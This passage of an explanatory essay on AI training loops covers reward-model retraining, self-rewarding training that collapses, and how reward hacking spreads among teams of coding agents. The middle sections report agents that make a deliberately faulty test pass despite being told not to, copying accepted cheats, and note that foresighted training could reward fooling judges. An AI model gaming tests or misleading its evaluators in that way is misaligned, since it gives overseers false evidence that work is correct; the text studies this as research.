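In effect, the steering term adds a bonus to a reply's reward if training the reward model on that reply would raise the scores of the policy's replies overall, and a penalty if it would lower them. When the labels are correct, training on an overrated reply usually lowers its score, so the term usually penalizes overrated replies.

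A one-dimensional version of the paper's simplest experiment shows what happens without the term. Suppose the policy outputs a single number y with true utility U(y) = 10 · exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at 10 when y = 2. The reward model is limited to straight lines through zero, r(y) = w · y. A penalty of 0.1y² for moving away from zero plays the role of the KL penalty. Each retraining sets w = U(y)/y, which makes the reward model exactly right about the current output.

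The ordinary gradient is w − 0.2y. The steering term is y · dw/dy, which equals U′(y) − w, where U′ is the slope of the true utility. When we add the two, w cancels and leaves U′(y) − 0.2y.

| Output y | True utility, and score after retraining | Slope w | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with steering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | +7.2 | +4.2 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | +4.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.5 | +1.9 | −5.0 |
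| 3.96 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −4.5 |

At y = 2 the policy has the best possible output, and the reward model scores it correctly. But the model's line keeps rising and predicts a score of 15 at y = 3, where the true utility is 7.4, so the ordinary gradient pushes the policy towards higher y. Retraining corrects the score at each new position, but the corrected line still slopes up, so the policy keeps moving. If the steps are small, the loop settles at about y = 3.96, with a true utility of 3.1. With the steering term, the policy follows the slope of the true utility and settles at about y = 1.94, with a utility of 9.99. Gauthier and colleagues call the failure to reach this better outcome alignment collapse.

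At the bad resting point, the reward model scores everything the policy produces correctly, so proxy and gold scores agree perfectly on current outputs and retraining again would change nothing. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues discuss reward models with this property, called performatively stable, and suggest that such a model would not be over-optimised. At this resting point the reward model is stable, but the policy achieves less than a third of the available utility.

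The steering term helps only if the labels are correct, because F is still a proxy score, just a later one. If a policy could produce replies that fool the judges, training on those replies would raise its future scores, so the steering term would give those replies a bonus. Training with foresight would then reward misleading the judges more than training without it would.

### Testing the steering term

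Gauthier and colleagues call their remedy foresighted policy optimisation. The exact steering term requires too much computation for a large model, so they use a simpler correction. It lowers a reply's score in proportion to how much the reward model overrates the reply, and lowers it further if retraining would change the score a lot.

They first tried the correction in a 50-dimensional version of the straight-line example, where only three dimensions affected true utility. Under standard training, the policy drifted into the 47 irrelevant dimensions, and true utility fell while the proxy reward stayed high. With the correction, the policy ended close to the best output. Another experiment used a small neural network as the reward model, with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the best output and then drifted away,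 while the corrected one converged on it. In both experiments, however, the correction used the true utility, which developers do not have. A policy would be expected to do better when its training objective includes the goal.

For language models, the researchers therefore added a variant that does not need the true utility when choosing replies. It compares the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score of a kind of reply, the reward model was probably overrating it. On the replies in their experiment, this estimate agreed with the judge about the direction of the error 93% of the time.

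The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight replies to one prompt, and the training program picked one and trained the policy to imitate it. The program then trained only the last layer of the reward model, using a comparison between that reply and a reference reply. Afterwards, another language model compared how the trained policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

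| Correction | Wins over standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the judge's preferences when choosing replies | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses only the last two reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 54.6% win rate comes from the fairer test of the idea, and it is a small advantage (p = 0.029, one-sided). The larger win rate is harder to interpret, because the judge of true quality during training was a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which scored each reply by the probability it assigned to the words. Choosing replies that the original model rates as probable keeps the policy close to where it started, which could help even without foresight about retraining. That policy was also cautious. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state that begins with "United", it replied that it had no information, while both other policies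 gave the right answer. The judging model in the TruthfulQA comparison was instructed to penalise confident false statements, which may have favoured this caution.

The researchers did not report a comparison with the untrained Llama model, so the experiment shows that the corrections helped but not that standard training had made the policy worse. The evidence for collapse comes from the mathematical derivation and the two small simulations. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards in every direction, but Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points in the neural-network simulation and found it false at all of them.

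### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in the other

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining made the reward model more reliable, but Gauthier and colleagues found that retraining could leave the policy stuck far from the goal. Several differences between their experiments could explain the different results.

| | Iterated RLHF, best configuration | Neural-network simulation, standard training |
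|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Language model with 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units |
| Data for retraining | All comparisons so far | The 50 most recent samples |
| Start of each round | Original policy | Latest policy |
| Number of rounds | 4 | 4,000 |
| Result | Gold score improved | Policy drifted away from the best output |

Gauthier and colleagues stress differences in the reward model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can represent. A straight line can't represent a peak however often someone refits it, so it will be wrong somewhere, and the policy moves towards the places where it overestimates the reward. When the researchers gave their neural network two layers of 256 units instead of 32, the collapse largely disappeared. Wolf and colleagues also got better results with larger reward models.

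In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, collapse required both a small reward model and a short memory. When they kept the reward model small but trained it on all past data, standard training came close to the best output. A buffer of 500 samples did not reliably have this effect. With a short memory, the reward model can forget that a region was bad once the policy has left it, and the policy can return. Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling all past data was the most effective choice.

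Resetting the policy probably matters too. In the runs by Wolf and colleagues that most resembled collapse, each round continued from the previous round's policy, as in the simulations. Four rounds may also be too few for a slow drift to appear, and neither study tested a large language model over hundreds of rounds with human judges.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is more pessimistic about retraining and argues that a policy and its evaluator often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. The survey cites Wolf and colleagues in support, but their reward models came closer to the gold model with each round. The straight-line example fits the survey's description much better. To tell which case applies, a developer can check whether the reward model can represent what people want, whether it still trains on old data, and whether each round starts from the previous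 round's policy.

### Accepted shortcuts get copied

A loop can also pass on its mistakes without retraining if later attempts use earlier ones as examples. Teams of AI agents work this way when they share a code repository or a record of past submissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on such teams, with 20,111 agents in total. Most of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

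Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

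Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

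From the second round on, agents could see what had been accepted. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment Vaid planted between zero and three accepted cheats in the record and tested several models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
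| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible.

An accepted cheat could have this effect because it shows agents how to pass the test, or because it suggests that cheating is allowed. There is evidence for both. Showing single agents a working cheat with no label or named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so the method alone had some effect. But agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled as accepted, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, so catching a cheat solves only part of the problem if other agents can still read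 it.

Whether cheating grows or dies out also depends on how much honest work surrounds it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for this. Suppose each agent sees k accepted programs, and a small fraction x of accepted programs are cheats. The chance of seeing one is then about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent who sees exactly one cheat copies it successfully, and u₀ the probability that an agent who sees none succeeds honestly. In the next round, cheats make up a fraction of about R · x of accepted work, where

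R = kθ₁ / u₀.

When cheating is rare, it spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 when honest agents succeed 80% of the time and about 1.7 when they succeed 30% of the time. Cheating therefore spreads more easily on hard tasks, because there are fewer honest successes to dilute the cheats. In one chain of agents working on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues found that cheating became more common after the agent that introduced it had left, and that the comments justifying the cheat became more persuasive as agents passed the cheat on.

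By this reasoning, Vaid's tasks are close to the worst case. No honest program can pass the faulty test, so every accepted program is a cheat. The very high rates of copying and the differences between models may not carry over to ordinary work, where most tests are sound. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Vaid also planted a single cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

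How much agents keep cheating once the example is gone depends on what they carry over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents given only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so starting afresh removed most of the effect. All of these models had fixed weights. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a later model's training data.

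Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. When the record had no labels, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them in the team chat that the test was faulty. When the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated after the same warning.

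## Can a closed loop correct itself?

Vaid designed the faulty tests in those experiments, so somebody outside the teams of agents knew which programs were correct. A closed loop has no such outsider, so any correction has to come from the system under change. The argument that this cannot work reliably is short:

1. A change counts as an improvement only by some criterion.
2. Nothing that a system computes from its own outputs contains more information about the outside world than the system already had.
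3. In a closed loop, the system also computes the criterion from its own outputs.

Therefore, selecting on the loop's scores can make the system increasingly self-consistent while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses, and the scores will look the same whether or not this happens. The third premise is true by definition. The other two also hold, but the second allows more than it seems to, and most of the disagreement is about how much more.

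### The need for a criterion

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. It defines "better" as better according to some evaluator, and traces the characteristic failures of these systems to their dependence on that evaluator.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show what happens when there is no evaluator at all. Suppose a new model R learns to imitate the outputs of the current model Q. The usual training loss is the average of −log R(x) over those outputs, and it splits into two parts:

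average loss = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R).

The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the current model's outputs are, and training R cannot change it. The KL divergence is lowest when R equals Q, so R can at best become an exact copy of the current model.

In practice the student sees only a finite sample, and copying then does slow damage. Let V be the probability that two randomly drawn outputs differ. If the next model reproduces a sample of N outputs exactly, two draws from it land on the same sampled output with probability 1/N, and otherwise they differ with probability V as before. The expected variety is therefore (1 − 1/N) · V. With N = 100, half of the variety has gone after 69 rounds on average, although every model was a perfect copy of its training data. (Mixing in outside data can prevent this.)

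So imitation alone doesn't push a model in any particular direction. But the loops people build also select among outputs, and without an outside judge they select using the model's own scores.

### What a system can learn from itself

The second premise is a theorem. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. According to the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

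I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Suppose X is the result of a coin toss in another room, and Y is a report of it that is right 80% of the time. The report carries about 0.28 bits of information about the toss. If Z is any copy, summary or analysis of the report, no guess based on Z will be right more than 80% of the time. A vote among a thousand copies of the report would be unanimous but still wrong 20% of the time.

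A language model's answers are not copies of a single report, though. Zenil and colleagues point out that the theorem limits the total information, which may be far more than a system has extracted so far. Their example is a list in which one entry is 1 and all the others are 0. If the list has eight entries, it contains 3 bits about where the 1 is. Someone who checks four entries finds the 1 half of the time and otherwise learns that it is among the other four, for an average of 2 bits. Checking the rest supplies the third bit with no new data. Similarly, a large number determines its factors, but finding them can take a great deal of computation.

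A model trained on much of what people have written holds far more information about the world than any single answer contains. Further computation can therefore improve its answers without any outside signal. The theorem implies that this improvement has a limit but doesn't establish where it is.

### An experiment with hidden rules

Zenil and colleagues tested how much an outside signal helps, using 48 hidden rules from a library of 11,250. Each rule generates a sequence of ones and zeros. Three loops started from the same eight digits of a sequence and added one digit in each of 14 cycles. The closed loop chose a rule that fitted the digits so far and added a digit predicted by that rule. The second loop received the true digit at a random position, and the third received it at the position where the predictions of its leading candidate rules were least certain.

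| Loop | Accuracy on a 64-digit continuation | Hidden rules found | Average cycles needed (15 if never found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.538 | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| True digit at a random position | 0.990 | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| True digit at the least certain position | 1.000 | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the closed loop learned almost nothing. All three loops stayed consistent with all the evidence they had accepted, so a consistency check could not have told them apart.

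This result follows almost directly from the design. Eight digits can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, so many of the 11,250 rules fit them. A digit that the chosen rule predicts can never count against that rule and can only eliminate its rivals, which usually include the true rule. The experiment clearly demonstrates the argument, but it can't show how much a closed loop might gain if it started with a lot of unused knowledge, as a language model does.

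### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A language model can be trained on problems whose answers aren't known. For each problem, the training program samples a group of answers from the model, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 32 answers to each problem.

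On two of the three training sets, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. At its best, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on competition problems from outside the training sets. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Training with correct answers kept improving the model.

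To see where early gains can come from, suppose that on every problem a model gives its most common answer 50% of the time and its second most common answer 40% of the time, and that one of the two is correct. Each round of training doubles the probability of the most common answer, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Round | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy if the favourite is right on 70% of problems | Accuracy if it is right on 40% |
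|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% | 44% |
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 43% |
| 2 | 80% | 61% | 42% |
| 3 | 89% | 65% | 41% |
| Limit | 100% | 70% | 40% |

In both cases, a single answer ends up as accurate as the majority vote was at the start. Accuracy therefore rises in the first case and falls in the second, but agreement, the only number available inside the loop, rises identically in both.

The mathematics of real training is similar. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement among a model's answers to a problem drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to other rewards that a model supplies for itself, including rewards for confidence. All of these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if the model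 tends to be right when it is confident and does harm if it doesn't. In the paper's experiments, every such method first improved the model and then damaged it. The timing of the decline depended more on the model than on engineering choices.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, so the last column of the table probably describes the problems people most want help with. Encouraging a model to try a wider range of answers won't fix this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that any form of exploration that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can keep the correct answer from disappearing but can't correct a wrong majority.

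### From agreement to collapse

In the invented example, accuracy never falls below that of the original vote, but in long training runs it can fall much further. When accuracy collapsed in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the model's self-assigned reward jumped and its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. Its replies had become almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximizes the reward because a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly.

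*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that earned full reward for wrong answers after 846 steps of training on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. The model still had the information needed to answer correctly, but its reward no longer depended on using it.

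Training on only a few problems is safer. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the 30 problems of a mathematics exam, without the answers, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems the model soon settles on an answer to each, after which all its samples agree and training no longer changes the model. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to collapse. It attributes the collapse to the problems sharing the model's parameters, which allows the same small bias to spread and grow across all of them. Removing a shared bias towards particular answers prevented that form of collapse, but in a neural network the instability then moved to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

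Shafayat and colleagues found that a small external signal, the correct answers for 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems), was enough to show when to stop training, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they used. They also delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems, and stabilised training by taking the majority answers from the original model once and never updating them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise separates the reward from the current policy, by taking it from a second view of the data, and reports much more stable training.

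These changes make it harder for a model to earn reward by repeating itself, but they don't detect a false belief that the model holds however the question is approached. A separate verifier has the same limitation if its training labels come from the model's consensus because, as *TRUER* (2026) points out, the verifier then learns the wrong majority answers too.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

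Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can turn a wrong majority into a right one, which would be impossible if each problem were independent of the others. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers and then tested it on 134 hard held-out problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance. Only 4.4% of the right majorities had become wrong.

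One reason is that even when the majority answer is wrong, training on it as the label still correctly penalises the many incorrect answers that differ from it, as *CoRE* (2026) notes.

The larger reason is that each training step combines the effects of many problems. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step, and at batch sizes of this order a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. What matters is how the effects of all the labels add up. Treat each problem's contribution to the update as an arrow. If B arrows have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, then

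(length of the sum)² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ).

Wilson and colleagues found that the updates from correct labels shared a direction (ρ of about 0.022 on problems with a right majority). The errors from majority voting were 30 to 60 times less aligned, no more than one would expect from random rewards. A hundred equally long vectors that point the same way add up to a hundred times the length of one, while a hundred unrelated ones add up to only about ten times that length. In a large batch, the errors therefore mostly cancel and the useful part remains.

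The researchers then deliberately corrupted correct labels and found that the number of errors mattered much less than whether they had something in common. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then flipped the same share by a rule, taking the reward from the longest correct answers and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. This reduced the cosine between the corrupted update and the correct one from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

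These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the information the model used to repair its wrong answers was already in what it knew about other problems. Self-agreement also helped less than correct labels did. On a standard set of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for correct labels. The gap was larger for a vote among 64 answers, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-agreement and to 84.5% with correct labels. Self-agreement mostly brought single answers closer to the vote.

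The study covers only 20 training steps on one model, and even over the steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The collapses that others report came after hundreds of steps. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the most widely shared error possible, so both sets of results fit the explanation that a closed loop can correct errors scattered across problems but tends to reinforce errors that the problems share, such as popular misconceptions.

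### Judging better than solving

People often recognise a good solution they could not have written. If a model can do the same, it can write several answers, pick the best and learn from it. This is probably the best objection to the closed-loop argument, because the model's judgement works somewhat like a better teacher, although it comes from the same weights.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how far this can go. In each round, their model writes several answers to every problem and scores them. The training program discards those with low scores, keeps the remaining answer that the model finds most probable per word, and trains the model on it. Write S for the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and V for its uncertainty about the selected ones.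 Lower is better for both. The gap between them, G = S − V, drives the improvement:

dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here α and β set how fast solving and judging improve, with α larger than β, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives the process. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), so the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, where improvement stops.

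In the simplest case, b is zero and the gap closes completely. Solving then improves by a total of αG₀/(α − β), where G₀ is the initial gap. If judging never improves (β = 0), solving ends up where judging began. If solving improves twice as fast as judging (α = 2β), it ends up G₀ above where judging began. A closed loop can therefore exceed its original judgement, but only by as much as the training improves that judgement.

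In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% on grade-school problems, though they measured this on problems from the training set. The selection did not use the correct answers. The predicted exponential curves fitted the uncertainty data well. Of three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, the one that had already been through all the usual stages of training improved most slowly and was close to its limit, so developers who start from a finished model should expect smaller gains than Phi-4-mini's.

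One weakness of the theory is that S and V measure the model's own confidence. A model collapsing onto wrong answers would also become less uncertain, perhaps just as smoothly. Only the accuracy figures, which relied on correct answers from outside the loop, show that these models improved. Sun and colleagues also assume that the judge stays ahead of the solver, so their equations can't predict when a judge will start to rate bad answers above good ones.

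An outside judge helps only if it has information that the model lacks. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On competition mathematics, this raised scores by 1.2 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a small Llama model. Whether the outside answers came early or late in training hardly mattered. On grade-school problems, where DeepSeek-V3 was only a few points better than the self-trained models, it raised one model's score by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 0.8.

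*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) shows this even more clearly. Over five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school problems and trained on those that passed a filter.

| Solutions kept for training | Start | Best round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% |
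| Those that match the majority answer | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct final answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the correct final answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Using the correct final answers instead of majority voting added less than one point, presumably because the majority is usually right on problems this easy. The last filter also used ordinary software to recalculate the arithmetic and look for contradictions between steps, which gave the loop information that neither the vote nor the final answer contained. This filter rejected about a third of the solutions with correct final answers, and accuracy was still rising in the fifth round.

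Language models aren't always better at judging answers than at producing them. Chen and colleagues report that, without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Self-correction still has some value when a model checks a draft against explicit requirements, such as a word limit. In one benchmark they cite, instructions that people wrote raised AI agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that models wrote for themselves made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of itself at the bottom, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement roughly follows this ranking. They also describe a case of training on code in which accuracy rose and then collapsed even though the reward was verifiable.

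### Every standard has Goodhart problems of its own

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more general difficulty. To show that optimising a proxy made things worse, someone has to judge the results by a standard. Gao and colleagues, for example, could say that optimisation had gone too far only because they treated a second reward model as the truth. But any standard precise enough to apply is imperfect, so optimising it could also go wrong, and showing that would require another standard. If this regress never ends, an external check seems to be just another proxy, with no inherent advantage over the one it is meant to correct.

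An imperfect check can still catch errors that another check misses, provided the two fail in different cases. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faulty answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faulty answers get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 10% do and the second check catches nothing new. This is why a second opinion from the same model adds so little, and why even a crude measure from another source can be useful. When two checks disagree, people know which answers to examine, though not which check is wrong.

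The regress is also much shorter for some goals than for others. If a mathematician wants a valid proof of a given statement, a proof checker's verdict is very nearly the goal itself. The mathematician can still doubt whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether it was worth proving. A university department that wants its research to matter has no measure that close to its goal, although its members may still agree that this year's work was worse than last year's. When people want conflicting things or haven't decided what they want, no measure can be faithful to the goal, and the fault lies in the goal rather than the proxy.

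If anything, the regress strengthens the case against closed loops. Every standard fails somewhere, so people need to be able to notice the failure and replace the standard. A closed loop can replace its standard only with another that the same system has produced.

### A data centre cut off from the world

The question matters in practice because AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an isolated system that improved itself against benchmarks would appear to approach superintelligence while its scores meant less and less outside the laboratory. He therefore disagrees with the many people who expect that once AI systems can do all AI research, superhuman abilities in every other field will soon follow, perhaps inside data centres that have little contact with the rest of the economy.

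Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, with limited transfer to other tasks. For most kinds of work, companies have plenty of writing about the work but few records of anyone doing it, so training on this material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because researchers inside the data centre could not tell whether a simulated skill was the real one. Some of the information they would need, such as what customers will buy, does not exist until people make their choices.

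As evidence that benchmarks mislead, Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. His point about customers is close to the data-processing inequality applied to an economy. Computation in a data centre can't produce information that isn't already there.

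A data centre can contain an external signal. Zenil and colleagues stress that a loop can run without people and still not be closed. A chess program that plays only against itself isn't closed, because the rules decide who wins. A system that writes its own conjectures and proofs isn't closed either if a sound proof checker can reject the proofs.

Events since Reed's essay appeared in May 2026 have made this reply much stronger. In October, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that the Lean proof checker had verified the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation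 in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a central algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both companies released AI-written proofs, with versions for Lean, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. All of these proofs could be checked without deploying a product or surveying customers.

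These results refute Reed's broadest claim, that a system can become good only by working on problems that come from slow, difficult interaction with the real world. Mathematics supplies as many problems as a system needs, and a checker can grade attempts as fast as the computers run. Parts of AI research have a similar advantage. For example, Karpathy needed only more computation to test his agent's changes on a larger model.

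The proofs are weaker evidence against his conclusion, which is about superintelligence in every domain. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but no comparable program can confirm that a drug slows Alzheimer's disease or that a company is well run. People had also chosen the questions and judged them important, in some cases decades earlier, and the models had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics. The proofs show what AI systems can now do where checking is possible, but not how much of that ability came from training against a checker, or whether such training makes a model better at work that nothing in the data centre can check.

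The main question is whether skills transfer in this way. Reed expects little transfer, but concedes that part of his case is a guess. Zhang's model, which trained only on grade-school problems, also improved from 45.5% to 51.2% on competition mathematics, but the two kinds of problem are closely related. If abilities gained in mathematics and programming carry over to medicine or business strategy, the shortage of signal in those fields matters less than Reed thinks. If they don't, he may well be right that AI will have to learn such work by doing it.

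Reed also concludes that policy-makers may be paying too much attention to AI that companies use internally to automate their own research. That doesn't follow, even if he is right about drugs and markets. A company could become far better at mathematics, programming and AI research in-house, because it can check much of that work itself. Advances in those three fields alone could have large effects on everyone else.

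## What a local maximum, a goal and an adversary each tell a loop

Feedback from different sources provides different amounts of information. Reaching a local maximum shows only that none of the small changes available to the loop would raise the score. Measuring a candidate against the goal shows how far off it is, and often in which direction. An adversary, a process rewarded for finding cases on which the current candidate fails, returns one such case. A very small programming task is enough to show how useful each kind of feedback is.

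### One program and three kinds of feedback

Suppose a loop has to write a program that returns the absolute value |x| of a whole number x from −3 to 3. The absolute value is the number without its minus sign, so −2 becomes 2. The loop has three tests, at 1, 2 and 3, and its first candidate is f(x) = x. This program passes all three tests but is correct for only four of the seven possible inputs.

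| Source of feedback | What the loop learns about f(x) = x | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Local maximum on the three tests | No small change passes more than 3 of 3 | Whether anything is wrong |
| Measurement against the goal | The outputs at −1, −2 and −3 are too low by 2, 4 and 6 | Which program would fix them |
| Adversary with the specification | The output at −1 should be 1 | Whether other inputs fail |

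The measurement is the most informative, but it requires the right answer for every input, which nobody has for most real programs, whereas the adversary needs only one case.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculate how much richer feedback can help in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their example, a solution has L steps with S options each. Their measure of difficulty grows as S to the power L if the feedback only says whether the whole solution is right, as S × L if it identifies the first wrong step, and as L if it also corrects that step. A six-digit combination lock would take at most a million tries with the first kind of feedback, 55 with the second and 7 with the third. An adversary's failing case is like pointing out a wrong digit, and including the correct output is like also giving the right digit.

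### Keeping the old tests

An adversary that has the specification adds the test f(−1) = 1, which f(x) = x fails. Suppose the loop then proposes x², which passes the new test but returns 4 at 2 and 9 at 3. If the loop has kept its original tests, it rejects x² and would accept |x|, which passes them all. If it has dropped them and tests only −1, it accepts x², which fixes the reported failure but is right on only three of the seven inputs, fewer than f(x) = x.

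Engineers who generate programs automatically from specifications use the version that keeps every test, and call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that each new candidate has to satisfy all the earlier counterexamples, so every round excludes at least one candidate. If there are finitely many candidates, the loop must eventually finish. A loop that keeps only the latest test has no such guarantee. After it accepts x², the adversary can choose 2 as the next test, and the loop can go back to f(x) = x, which is correct there. It could alternate between the two programs forever, as opponents in adversarial training sometimes cycle between strategies.

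The choice of counterexample matters too. A test at −2 would have ruled out both x and x² by itself, because they return −2 and 4. The smallest counterexample, −1, rules out only x. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) proves a related result about infinite classes of programs: a loop that always receives the smallest counterexample can't learn any more of these classes than a loop that receives arbitrary counterexamples.

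Passing all four tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, since one that returned |x| everywhere except at −3 would also pass. With seven inputs, the adversary can check every one, so finding no error proves the program correct. Usually it can't check everything. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it.

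### An adversary without the specification

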